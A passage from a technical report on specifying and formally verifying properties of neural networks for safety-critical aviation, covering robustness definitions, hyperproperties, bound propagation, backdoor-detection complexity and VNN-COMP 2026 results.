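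Listing the data properties together shows that two of them, representativeness and balance, can conflict. Suppose a simpler version of TaxiNet only classifies each image as "near the line" or "far from the line", and the aircraft is near the line 95% of the time. Out of 10,000 images, a representative data set has about 500 far ones and a balanced data set has 5,000, so no data set can be both. Agogino and colleagues consider the bias of a balanced set desirable for a classifier, which might otherwise choose the common class too often.

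However, a score on balanced data is a poor guide to performance in use. If the network is right about 99% of near images and 80% of far ones, it scores 89.5% on the balanced set but about 98% in operation. The developers could train on balanced data and test on representative data, but the same report also requires training and test data to have the same distribution. The developers would have to decide which requirement to relax and record why.

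Dividing properties between model and data omits the rest of the component. Agogino and colleagues leave the supporting code and the component's internal architecture to conventional engineering processes, but they rely on that architecture to filter out images outside the ODD, such as a completely black frame, before they reach the network. If the filter fails, the fault is in neither the model nor the data, so the assessor needs another entry for it.

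### By logical form

Seshia and colleagues sort specifications by meaning into ten classes, which range from system-level specifications to specifications for the training algorithm. They note that the classes overlap. They also sort specifications by how much of a system's behaviour someone must examine to find a violation.

For a trace property, one execution is enough. The range requirement on TaxiNet's heading estimate is a trace property, since a single image with an estimate of 100 degrees violates it. A hyperproperty needs at least two executions. Monotonicity is an example:

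∀*x*₁, *x*₂: *x*₁ ≼ *x*₂ ⇒ *f*(*x*₁) ≤ *f*(*x*₂)

For TaxiNet, *x*₁ ≼ *x*₂ could mean that the aircraft was at least as far to the right in the second image as in the first, with everything else equal. Suppose the true positions are 1 and 2 metres and the network estimates 1.4 and 1.2. Each estimate is well within the 3-metre limit, so neither image shows a fault on its own, but the pair violates monotonicity because the estimate moved left when the aircraft moved right.

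Local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of one fixed input, is a trace property, while global robustness compares all pairs of nearby inputs and is a hyperproperty. Seshia and colleagues point out that these pairwise hyperproperties are in theory not much harder to verify than trace properties, since a tool can treat two copies of the network as one program. Fairness is often a probabilistic hyperproperty, so checking it requires statistics over many executions.

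Classifying properties by form also shows which ones are related. Robustness, individual fairness and semantic invariance (for example, a car detector gives the same answer wherever the car is in the picture) all require similar inputs to receive similar outputs, but they differ in what counts as similar. A method developed for one may therefore work for another.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, propose three categories:

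- **Geometric properties** depend on distances around the data and not on what the data mean. Local robustness belongs here, and so does local equivalence, which requires two networks to give similar outputs for the same input. A developer who has pruned TaxiNet could use local equivalence to compare the smaller network with the original.
- **Hyperproperties** require guarantees for any input, including inputs far from the data. Examples are global robustness and global equivalence.
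- **Domain-specific properties** depend on what the inputs and outputs mean. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network that receives five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and outputs one of five advisories. One of its properties is that if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

The type of input limits which domain-specific properties engineers can write. They can express "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of ACAS Xu's measurements, but they cannot express the position of the centreline as ranges of TaxiNet's pixel values. Few domain-specific properties are therefore available for TaxiNet apart from limits on its outputs.

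The two classifications use "hyperproperty" differently. Seshia and colleagues (2018) count the executions needed to show a violation, while Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) emphasise the range of inputs that the guarantee covers. TaxiNet's heading requirement covers every possible image, but a single image can violate it, so it fits the 2025 description of a hyperproperty but not the 2018 one. The reverse is true of local equivalence, which counts as geometric although checking it requires running two networks.

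The number of executions and networks that a property involves affects which tools can check it. Cordeiro and colleagues report that VNN-LIB, the usual format for giving properties to verification tools, cannot express properties of several networks at once, and that hyperproperties need special tooling. A developer who knows the form of a property can therefore find out early whether standard tools will accept it. The 2025 categories have no obvious place for average accuracy or calibration, because these describe performance over a population of inputs and give no guarantee about any particular input.

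### Lists of qualities

Quality models are further removed from checkable properties. The general software standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023 has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the quality model to AI systems, with additions such as robustness, transparency and intervenability, the degree to which an operator can step in to prevent harm. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomous systems also need qualities such as privacy, sustainability and respect for social norms.

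Such lists are useful at the start of a project because they are broad. None of the TaxiNet properties discussed so far concerns security or maintainability, and a quality model would reveal both omissions. But the list only names qualities. For "reliability", it doesn't specify a failure, a period of use or an acceptable probability. Two teams can also agree that their component must have a quality but mean different things by it.

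### Several properties called robustness

Agogino and colleagues collect definitions of robustness from aviation documents and then propose their own. Two imaginary versions of TaxiNet show how much the definitions differ. For both, the permitted error is 3 metres and the ODD covers all daylight hours with a clean lens. In both, a small change to the pixels never moves the position estimate by more than 10 centimetres. The "afternoon" network is accurate in the morning but 4 metres wrong in afternoon light. The "muddy-lens" network is accurate all day, but when mud covers the lens it still outputs an ordinary-looking estimate that can be 5 metres wrong.

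| Document | What robustness means | Afternoon network | Muddy-lens network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFE 87, an aerospace industry project (2020) | For numerical outputs, bounded sensitivity of the output to the input | Passes | Passes |
| CoDANN, by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean (2020) | Small variations in the input yield small variations in the output | Passes | Passes |
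| EASA concept paper (2024) | The system maintains its performance under all foreseeable operating conditions | Fails | Fails, if mud is foreseeable |
| Draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 | The model copes with adverse conditions, such as edge cases. "Stability" is a separate term for keeping the intended response under bounded changes within the ODD | Passes on robustness, fails on stability | Fails on robustness, passes on stability |
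| DO-178C, for conventional avionics software | The software continues to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions | Passes, since afternoon light is normal | Fails |
| Agogino and colleagues (2024) | The model maintains its intended behaviour under bounded variation in the input, and does not violate its requirement on inputs from outside the ODD | Fails | Fails |

The verdicts depend partly on interpretation, such as whether mud is an "adverse" condition or a reason to stop using the camera. Even so, a supplier could truthfully call the afternoon network robust in CoDANN's sense, and a customer with EASA's 2024 definition in mind would expect it to work at 3 p.m.

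The AFE 87 and CoDANN definitions concern only how much the output changes, so a network that outputs zero for every image satisfies them. The definition by Agogino and colleagues refers to intended behaviour, which excludes that network but requires someone to know the intended output for the altered image. This is easy if the alteration is a slight change in brightness, since the aircraft's position stays the same, but harder if the altered image no longer corresponds to any real scene.

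A classifier also should not be required to be robust everywhere, because its label has to change at the decision boundaries. Suppose a network must label each image "left" or "right" of the line, and no small change to an image may ever alter the label. A long series of small changes could turn a "left" image into a "right" one, so the network would have to give both the same label. Agogino and colleagues therefore exempt the decision boundaries from the robustness requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar idea, confidence-based robustness, which allows the label to change only near a boundary.

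Farrell and colleagues use the word in another sense, for a system that keeps working after a fault or an incorrect input, possibly at a lower level of service. An aircraft that detected the mud and stopped safely could satisfy this definition even though its network's estimate was 5 metres wrong. A catalogue entry should therefore give the size and type of change, the permitted effect and the level at which the property applies, whatever the property is called.

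### Which technique can establish which property

The table below was compiled for this report, not taken from a published catalogue. "Prove" means the technique can determine whether the property holds for every case in a stated range. "Estimate" means it gives a figure with some uncertainty. "Search" means it can find a violation but cannot rule one out. "Enforce" means it builds or modifies the component so that the property holds. A dash means the technique is not a natural choice for that property.

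| Property | Formal verification | Testing | Statistical evaluation | Simulation | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cover the ODD | — | Search for gaps | Estimate | — | — |
| Output stays within a range | Prove | Search | — | Search | Enforce |
| Local robustness | Prove | Search | Estimate | — | — |
| Monotonicity | Prove, if the inputs are measured quantities | Search | Estimate | Search | Enforce, if the inputs are measured quantities |
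| Accuracy over the ODD | — | Search | Estimate | Estimate | — |
| Calibration | — | — | Estimate | Estimate | — |
| Reliability in use | — | Search | Estimate | Estimate | — |
| Aircraft never leaves the runway | Prove, for a model of the closed loop | Search | — | Search | Enforce, under stated assumptions |
| Probability of leaving the runway is at most 0.001 | Prove, for a probabilistic model of the loop | — | Estimate | Estimate | Enforce, under stated assumptions |
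| Users understand the outputs | — | — | Estimate, from user studies | — | — |

No technique in the table proves accuracy over the ODD, because only labelled images have a known correct answer. The proofs about the runway are possible because "on the runway" is defined precisely by the aircraft's position. But they apply to a mathematical model of the camera, network, controller and aircraft, so the developer also needs evidence that this model resembles the real system.

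Techniques in the same row can be used together. Searching for violations of local robustness usually takes less effort than attempting a proof, and a counterexample makes the proof attempt unnecessary. Enforcement instead changes the component, so the network alone may still violate the property, as with the cut-off on the heading estimate.

Some methods do not fit neatly into one column. Agogino and colleagues describe a formal method that translates the trained model into a C program, turns the program into a logical formula, and counts its solutions to find how often the property holds. The result is a probability, as in statistical evaluation, but it comes from exact counting instead of a sample. The probability depends on an assumed distribution of inputs, which is hard to justify for camera images.

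### Choosing techniques by radar plot

Farrell and colleagues propose choosing techniques by the characteristics of the whole system. One group at their workshop rated case studies, including a fire-fighting drone and an underwater vehicle, from 0 to 5 on ten criteria. The criteria include the risk, how open the environment is, how complex the perception component is, how strict regulation is and how quickly a human would have to take over. The group also scored how much each system needs to be checked for six properties, such as safety, security and fairness.

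A radar plot shows these scores as a shape, with one axis for each criterion. All the case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change in their environment, but they differed widely on human take-over time and regulation. Farrell and colleagues propose drawing similar plots for verification techniques, showing how well each handles each characteristic, and looking for a technique whose shape matches the system's. For example, they suggest runtime verification as a protective wrapper around a high-risk system and bounded model checking for complex perception.

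The plots make it easy to compare systems and could prompt a team to discuss characteristics it had overlooked. But Farrell and colleagues describe the scores as the group's subjective, discrete ratings, not points on a numerical scale. A risk score of 4 therefore doesn't mean twice the risk of a 2, and another group might score the same drone differently. The shape and area of a radar plot also depend on the order of its axes, which is arbitrary. Teams cannot yet use the method to select a technique, because it requires plots for the techniques, and the workshop produced them only for systems.

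The suggestion about bounded model checking is also a plausible match that could mislead. Agogino and colleagues warn that model size and complexity limit formal verification, so a complex camera network might need rigorous checking and still be too large for the tool.

A more basic difficulty is that the plot describes a whole system, but the choice of technique depends on the property. TaxiNet would have one plot, although its requirements call for several techniques. The system's scores could help a team decide how much effort to spend on assurance, but the team would still have to choose a technique for each property.

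## Properties for formal verification

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves acceptably on every input in a defined set, whereas testing and statistical evaluation examine only a sample of inputs. The developer has to define both the set and the acceptable behaviour mathematically. Because the tool checks the network only against these definitions, a proof is useful only to the extent that they capture the intended requirement.

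### Preconditions and postconditions

Most properties that verification tools accept have the same form: for every input that satisfies a precondition, the output satisfies a postcondition. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write this for a network *f* as

∀*x* ∈ *X*: *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y*

where *X* contains the inputs that satisfy the precondition and *Y* the permitted outputs. An input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y* is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the property.

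The heading range from the sample catalogue entry is an output bound. Written in this form, it is

0 ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ 1 for *i* = 1, …, 216,000 ⇒ −90 ≤ *f*_heading(*x*) ≤ 90

This precondition admits every possible image, including random noise.

For TaxiNet's position estimate, local robustness around a recorded image *x*₀ is

‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |*f*_pos(*x*) − *f*_pos(*x*₀)| ≤ δ

The expression ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value, so the precondition allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once. The value *f*_pos(*x*₀) is a constant, computed by running the network on *x*₀. For a classifier, the postcondition is that *x* and *x*₀ receive the same class. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition in that form.

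The 3-metre limit on TaxiNet's position error can determine δ. Suppose the estimate for *x*₀ is 2.2 metres from the labelled position, which leaves a margin of 0.8 metres. If a tool proves local robustness with δ = 0.8, then every image within ε of *x*₀ receives an estimate within 3 metres of that label. This conclusion depends on the error at *x*₀ as well as the proof, because local robustness only limits how far the estimates can be from the one for *x*₀.

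ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance network from the previous section, has five inputs. Write *d* for the distance to the other aircraft, β for its bearing (0 means straight ahead) and ψ for its heading relative to one's own (π radians means that it is flying in the opposite direction). The remaining two inputs are the speeds. The rule that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching becomes

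*d*₁ ≤ *d* ≤ *d*₂, |β| ≤ β₀, ψ ≥ ψ₀, both speeds within stated ranges ⇒ *y*_clear > min(*y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄, *y*₅)

An aviation expert has to choose the constants, but nobody has to label any data. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the *lowest* of its five scores, so the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the minimum. An engineer used to classifiers that choose the highest score could easily reverse the inequality and prove the wrong statement.

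### Checking with a solver

One way to verify a property is to have a solver search for a counterexample. The engineer, or a program, describes the network to the solver as a list of constraints. The weighted sums in each layer are linear equations. The usual activation function, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), is a choice between two linear cases:

(*z* ≥ 0 and output = *z*) or (*z* < 0 and output = 0)

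The list also includes the precondition and the negation of the postcondition. If the solver finds values that satisfy everything on the list, they include a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved the property.

Once each ReLU neuron is fixed as active or inactive, all the constraints are linear, and a linear program can quickly check the property for that combination. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers rule out most of these in large groups, but there may still be many left to check.

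### Checking by propagating bounds

The alternative is to compute, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every value each neuron can take. If the resulting output range lies inside the permitted set, the property holds. If it doesn't, the property may still hold, because the computed range can be wider than the true one.

A tiny network shows how this happens. Let

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*), with 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1

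where two separate neurons compute the two terms. The output is always 0, so the property |*y*| ≤ 0.5 is true. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1]. It doesn't record that the two neurons always have the same value, so it must allow for one being 0 while the other is 1, and it gives *y* the range [−1, 1]. This range does not prove the property. Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem:

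| Input range | Range of each ReLU | Range computed for *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | No proof |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | Proof |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] | Proof |

Every permitted input is in one of the two halves, so the two proofs together establish the original property. A stricter property, such as |*y*| ≤ 0.1, needs more pieces, in this case ten. No finite number of pieces is enough to prove that *y* is exactly 0.

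Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. If the tool stores each neuron's range as a linear function of *x*, it records that both neurons equal *x* on [0, 1], so subtracting them gives 0 without splitting. In larger networks the linear bounds are usually approximate too, because a ReLU is not linear when its input may be positive or negative.

Splitting the input is practical only when there are few inputs. Halving each of TaxiNet's 216,000 pixel ranges would produce 2²¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ boxes. Tools for image networks therefore often split on the state of a neuron, with one branch where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. The tool PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. Combining bounds with splitting, known as branch and bound, has largely closed the gap between the two approaches. Many tools also begin with a quick search for a counterexample.

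Both approaches usually treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the installed network rounds at every step. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how this caused contradictory verdicts near the edge of a property. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of the software. A developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than required, for example an error of at most 2.99 metres when the limit is 3.

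### Properties that compare two inputs

Local robustness guarantees nothing about images far from the recorded ones. Boetius and Leue point out that local properties cover the input space only sparsely, and that a network in use will very probably receive inputs outside the covered regions. The relational properties, which Seshia and colleagues call hyperproperties, compare the outputs for two inputs and can cover the whole input domain.

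**Global robustness** requires any two nearby inputs to receive similar outputs. For numerical outputs, Boetius and Leue use

‖*x* − *x*′‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖∞ ≤ δ

and for a classifier the postcondition is class(*f*(*x*)) = class(*f*(*x*′)).

**A Lipschitz bound** limits the change in the output in proportion to the change in the input:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *K*‖*x* − *x*′‖

If *K* is 20 metres per unit of pixel change, altering every pixel by at most 0.01 moves TaxiNet's position estimate by at most 0.2 metres. A network with this bound is also globally robust, with δ = *K*ε. The reverse does not follow, since a globally robust network's output may still change very steeply as long as no change exceeds δ.

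**Monotonicity** in input *i* requires that raising this input, with all the others fixed, never lowers the output:

*x*′ = *x* + *t***e**ᵢ with *t* ≥ 0 ⇒ *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)

Here **e**ᵢ has a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. Regulators impose such rules on credit scoring, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The definition needs the phrase "with all the others fixed". Boetius and Leue's printed formula for an output that must not increase omits it and compares any two input vectors where the first's *i*-th value is at most the second's. Two applicants with the same *i*-th value satisfy this condition in both directions, so they must receive equal scores. No other input can then affect the score, which they surely did not intend.

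**Individual fairness** requires similar people to receive similar treatment. It is a Lipschitz condition in which *d*(*x*, *x*′) measures how much two people differ in respects relevant to the decision:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *K* · *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Someone has to choose *d*, and that choice determines what counts as unfair. Athavale and colleagues use a related definition that separates the sensitive attributes *s*, such as gender, from the others, *n*:

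‖*n* − *n*′‖ ≤ ε and *s* ≠ *s*′ ⇒ class(*f*(*s*, *n*)) = class(*f*(*s*′, *n*′))

Engineers can check any of these with a tool built for ordinary properties by combining two copies of the network into one that takes the pair (*x*, *x*′) as input and outputs the pair (*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)). The precondition links the two inputs and the postcondition links the two outputs, so a relational property becomes an ordinary one. The combined network has twice as many neurons, which squares the worst-case number of ReLU combinations.

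Some tools accept only a box as a precondition, meaning a lower and upper bound for each input, and a box cannot directly express that *x* and *x*′ are close. Boetius and Leue solve this with small auxiliary networks, built by hand rather than trained. For global robustness, the box contains an image *x* and a vector of changes τ, each between −ε and ε. An auxiliary network computes *x*′ = *x* + τ and clips the result to the pixel range, which needs only ReLUs because max(*a*, *b*) = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b*. Two copies of the main network process *x* and *x*′, and another auxiliary network computes δ minus the largest difference between their outputs. The property holds if this number is never negative for any input in the box.

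According to Ladner and colleagues, the developers of VNN-LIB, a standard input format, released version 2.0 in 2026. This version permits several networks in one property, which removes the limitation that Cordeiro and colleagues reported. The 2026 competition included 50 problems in the new format on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks.

### Global robustness near decision boundaries

A classifier that outputs more than one class cannot satisfy plain global robustness, because its label has to change at the decision boundaries. A numerical output, such as TaxiNet's estimate, can satisfy it, because the property allows changes of up to δ at each small step, and these can add up as the aircraft moves.

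Athavale and colleagues respond by applying the requirement only where the classifier is confident. A classifier's last step usually converts its scores into numbers that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and they define the confidence conf(*f*(*x*)) as the largest of these. Their property is

‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε and conf(*f*(*x*)) > κ ⇒ class(*f*(*x*)) = class(*f*(*x*′))

with a separate tolerance for each input if necessary. Suppose a network labels images "left" or "right" of the centreline and κ is 0.9. The label may change at the line, but the confidence must drop to 0.9 or below before an image comes within ε of the change. The developer learns that no change within ε can reverse an answer given with a confidence above 0.9. The surrounding system can use this during operation by treating the less confident answers as uncertain.

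A network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies the property trivially, so the evidence should include the share of realistic inputs on which the confidence exceeds κ. Boetius and Leue formalise an alternative property that gives the classifier an extra output meaning "not robust here" and requires two nearby inputs to share a class unless at least one receives this output. A network that always gives this output also satisfies the alternative property trivially.

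Athavale and colleagues tested their method on four networks with up to 50 neurons each, trained on tables of personal data. For a network that rates credit risks, the tool found counterexamples to global robustness at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75, even for large input distances. The other three networks were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

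The fairness results were more mixed. The tool proved in about 10 seconds that changing gender could not reverse the credit network's decisions at a confidence above 0.5. For a network that predicts reoffending, it found counterexamples involving ethnicity at a confidence threshold of 0.99 and reported a proof only at 0.999, after almost three hours.

That last proof deserves little weight. The tool approximates the softmax function with straight-line segments, and the paper's error bound is at least 0.01 for the settings used. To cover true confidences above κ, the tool must check the approximate network at a threshold of κ minus this error. If the check itself uses a threshold of 0.999, the paper's soundness theorem covers only true confidences above 1.009, which are impossible. The counterexample at 0.99 is more informative, since it suggests that the network can be very confident and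 still change its answer when a person's ethnicity changes.

### Which properties are harder to decide

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) compares how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether ReLU networks have various security properties. Many of these problems are co-NP-complete. When such a property is false, there is a short certificate (essentially a counterexample) that a computer can check quickly. But no known algorithm decides every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

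| Question about a ReLU network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does the output stay within bounds for a range of inputs? | co-NP-complete |
| Do two networks always give the same output? | co-NP-complete |
| Is the output monotone in one input? | co-NP-complete |
| Does switching a protected attribute ever change the class? | co-NP-complete |
| Is the output independent of a secret input? | co-NP-complete |
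| Is there a patch of pixels, drawn from a fixed set of values, that forces one class on every image? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level higher |
| Does the output stay safe for every set of weights within given tolerances? | ∀ℝ-complete, a class for problems with polynomial equations |

Wurm treats individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition, and so as a case of global robustness, which his earlier work had already classified. In the first five questions, the network is fixed and the property must hold "for all inputs". Comparing two inputs instead of one adds another "for all" of the same kind, which doesn't raise the complexity class. An existing tool can therefore decide monotonicity once someone has translated the question. The running time may still be much longer, because these classes ignore the extra computation needed for the second copy of the network.

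The question about a patch of pixels is whether the network has a backdoor. An attacker who supplied some of the training data may have taught the network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. The verifier must determine whether there is a single pattern that works for all images, and combining "there is" with "for all" makes the problem harder. If a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is true, no procedure that makes a limited number of calls to a robustness verifier can always settle the question. Proving that TaxiNet is robust around each test image is therefore no evidence that it lacks a backdoor.

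A network's weights can also be uncertain, because radiation can flip a bit in an aircraft's memory and analogue chips store every weight imprecisely. The constraints then multiply unknown weights by unknown inputs, so the linear methods described above, which rely on fixed weights, no longer apply. Wurm shows that tightening the tolerances does not make the problem easier in the worst case. His proof assumes that the network uses some weights in two places, which is normal in image networks. It is not yet known how hard the problem is for a single faulty weight.

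Wurm says that he used a language model to propose formalisations and draft arguments, and that he checked every proof. The monotonicity result agrees with his own earlier paper on checking rules extracted from networks. All the results describe the worst case, so particular networks can be much easier to verify.

### What tools can prove in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests how well verification tools work in practice. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition and a postcondition. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. The 2026 edition compared thirteen tools, and the table shows how widely that year's problems vary.

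| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Property | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules for advisories | 186 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 30 | All variants of a sentence receive the correct class | 1,080 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | Control output stays close to a linear function of the aircraft's state | 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness | 200 |
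| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Local robustness, with changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 92%, and PyRAT settled 79%. A simple baseline that tries one quick attack and then one round of linear bounds settled 46%.

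Ten years ago the ACAS Xu problems were at the limit of what formal verification could solve. In their original evaluation they took between seconds and days, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each.

The 94% depends on the choice of problems, so a developer can't expect to prove the same share of properties for a new network. Almost a third of the problems came from the sentence filter, which has only 4,000 parameters. The participants also voted on which benchmarks to include in the main track, and the proposers of several benchmarks removed the easiest cases beforehand. These choices shift the figure in different directions.

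An experiment behind one of the benchmarks is a better guide because it covers complete test sets. The benchmark's proposer trained classifiers so that their robustness would be easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 small photographs per network. One network classified 84% of the photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the tool proved that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range could not cause an error, and for 7% it gave no answer. Another network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%. Training for provability evidently reduces accuracy, and training for larger changes reduces it further. Each of these photographs contains 3,072 numbers, and each TaxiNet image contains 70 times as many.

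The verdicts are sometimes wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, one for the winner and none for Vibecheck. For most problems nobody knows the true answer in advance, so a false proof can be detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. An assessor could ask for two independent tools to prove the same property. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would make it much less important who or what wrote the tool.

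Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review from February 2026, cover a wider range of methods. They selected 46 studies, published between 2020 and June 2025, from 916 search results and sorted them into eight groups:

- reachability and over-approximation, which includes bound propagation
- solvers for logical formulas (SMT), with abstraction and refinement
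- integer programming
- model checking
- runtime verification
- shielding
- control barrier functions
- risk verification

Only some of these methods prove properties of the network itself. Others, such as runtime verification and shielding, supervise it during operation. The review names three main gaps: the methods do not scale to large and complex models, they are poorly integrated with training, and researchers have seldom validated them in real use. The competition results support the concern about scale. However, the review covers 46 studies, which is few for the field. Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries that do not carry the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where α,β-CROWN's developers published part of their method.

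### Whether a distance between pixels captures the requirement

The most common criticism of local robustness is that a limit on pixel changes does not express what engineers mean by the requirement. R-RAV's engineers required robustness to small pixel perturbations, presumably because they cared about noise, light and camera movement. The set of images within ε of *x*₀ matches some of these effects badly.

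Suppose that in a simplified taxiing image the tarmac has brightness 0.2 and the centreline 0.8. If the camera moves so that the line shifts sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edges change by 0.6, so ε, the largest change allowed at any pixel, must be at least 0.6 to include the shifted image. But a uniformly grey image of brightness 0.5 differs from the original by only 0.3 at every pixel. Any ε large enough to include the harmless shift therefore also includes an image with no centreline, for which no estimate can be justified.

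The criticism does not apply to every use. Sensor noise and rounding do change many pixels slightly and independently, and for them a small ε is a reasonable description. For other effects, engineers can build the precondition from the change that they have in mind. A uniform change in brightness needs only one unknown number, *b*:

*x*(*b*) = *x*₀ + *b*, with −0.1 ≤ *b* ≤ 0.1

A few ReLUs keep the values between 0 and 1, and the tool treats this step as an extra first layer. Changing the brightness does not move the aircraft, so the postcondition can use the label *p*₀ directly: |*f*_pos(*x*(*b*)) − *p*₀| ≤ 3. The property now limits the error under a realistic change to the value in the safety requirement.

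Rotation is harder because it changes the correct heading estimate as well as the image. If the aircraft turns by an angle α from its original heading θ₀, the postcondition must be |*f*_heading(*x*(α)) − (θ₀ + α)| ≤ δ. The pixels also depend on α in a complicated way. To handle this, the MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to compute the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the camera moves. The resulting box contains every image from the movement, so a proof for the box covers all of them. The box also contains many images that no movement produces, which makes the proof harder. The permitted movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and a taxiing aircraft constantly exceeds both.

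A learned image generator permits larger changes. The taxiing benchmark uses the generator from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. Placing the generator in front of the controller network gives a combined network with four inputs, and the precondition becomes a range of positions and headings. Another benchmark uses a generator to shear (slant) handwritten digits. These proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce skid marks, the proof does not cover runways that have them, so the developer needs separate evidence that the generator is realistic.

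The same problem arises with language. For the sentence filter, the precondition is the smallest box that contains a set of generated variants of a sentence, each converted into a list of 30 numbers. Part of the box may correspond to no sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside it. Semantic preconditions reduce the gap between the formula and the meaning, but someone still has to check how much of the intended change they cover.

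### Narrowing the precondition until the proof succeeds

A developer whose proof attempt fails can always try a smaller set of inputs. Suppose passing clouds can change the brightness of TaxiNet's images by up to 0.1, and the verification tool runs out of time on the full range but succeeds for changes of up to 0.02. An entry marked "robust to brightness changes: proved" would be true but would cover only a fifth of the range that matters. In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition, so every postcondition is provable.

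Benchmarks can encourage this habit. In a VNN-COMP benchmark on power grids, the size of the input changes and the permitted violation were adjusted according to whether a standard attack found counterexamples easily. This makes sense for comparing tools, since they can't be compared on trivial problems. In a safety argument, the same numbers must come from the system requirement, and the developer should record them before running the tool.

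Narrow preconditions are acceptable if together they cover the required range. The developer in the example could prove the property on five slices of *b*, from −0.1 to −0.06, from −0.06 to −0.02 and so on, just as two halves were enough for *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*). If the proof succeeds on four slices but the fifth contains a counterexample, the developer also learns which brightness causes the problem. For ACAS Xu, dividing each of the five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, which is a lot of work but feasible. A VNN-COMP benchmark on safety certificates for controllers requires its properties to hold over the whole bounded state space, which has two to six dimensions.

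This reply fails for raw pixels, where even two ranges per input give far too many boxes. Proofs around individual images will leave almost all of the input space uncovered, however many images the developer uses. The developer could also report only the images for which the tool succeeded. It is more honest to fix ε in advance, draw the images at random from data that represent the ODD, and report how many ended in a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A result such as "proved for 660 of 1,000 images, refuted for 270, undecided for 70" is a statistical estimate, with proofs as its measurements, of how often the property holds around typical images.

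## Properties for testing and what coverage measures

A test, unlike a proof about a mathematical model, can include the real camera and installed software. But the tester has to choose the inputs and needs an oracle, which is any way of telling whether an output is right.

The formula for TaxiNet's heading range is itself the oracle, but checking accuracy requires the aircraft's true position for each image. Video from routine taxiing usually lacks this information, so a tester may have thousands of realistic images and no oracle for the accuracy of the estimates.

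### Testing without a known answer

Testers who lack an oracle can build several systems for the same task and look for inputs on which they disagree. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, call this a pseudo-oracle and warn that separately built systems can make the same mistake. This is likely if the systems share training data. Five networks trained only on morning images could all misread afternoon shadows in the same way, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

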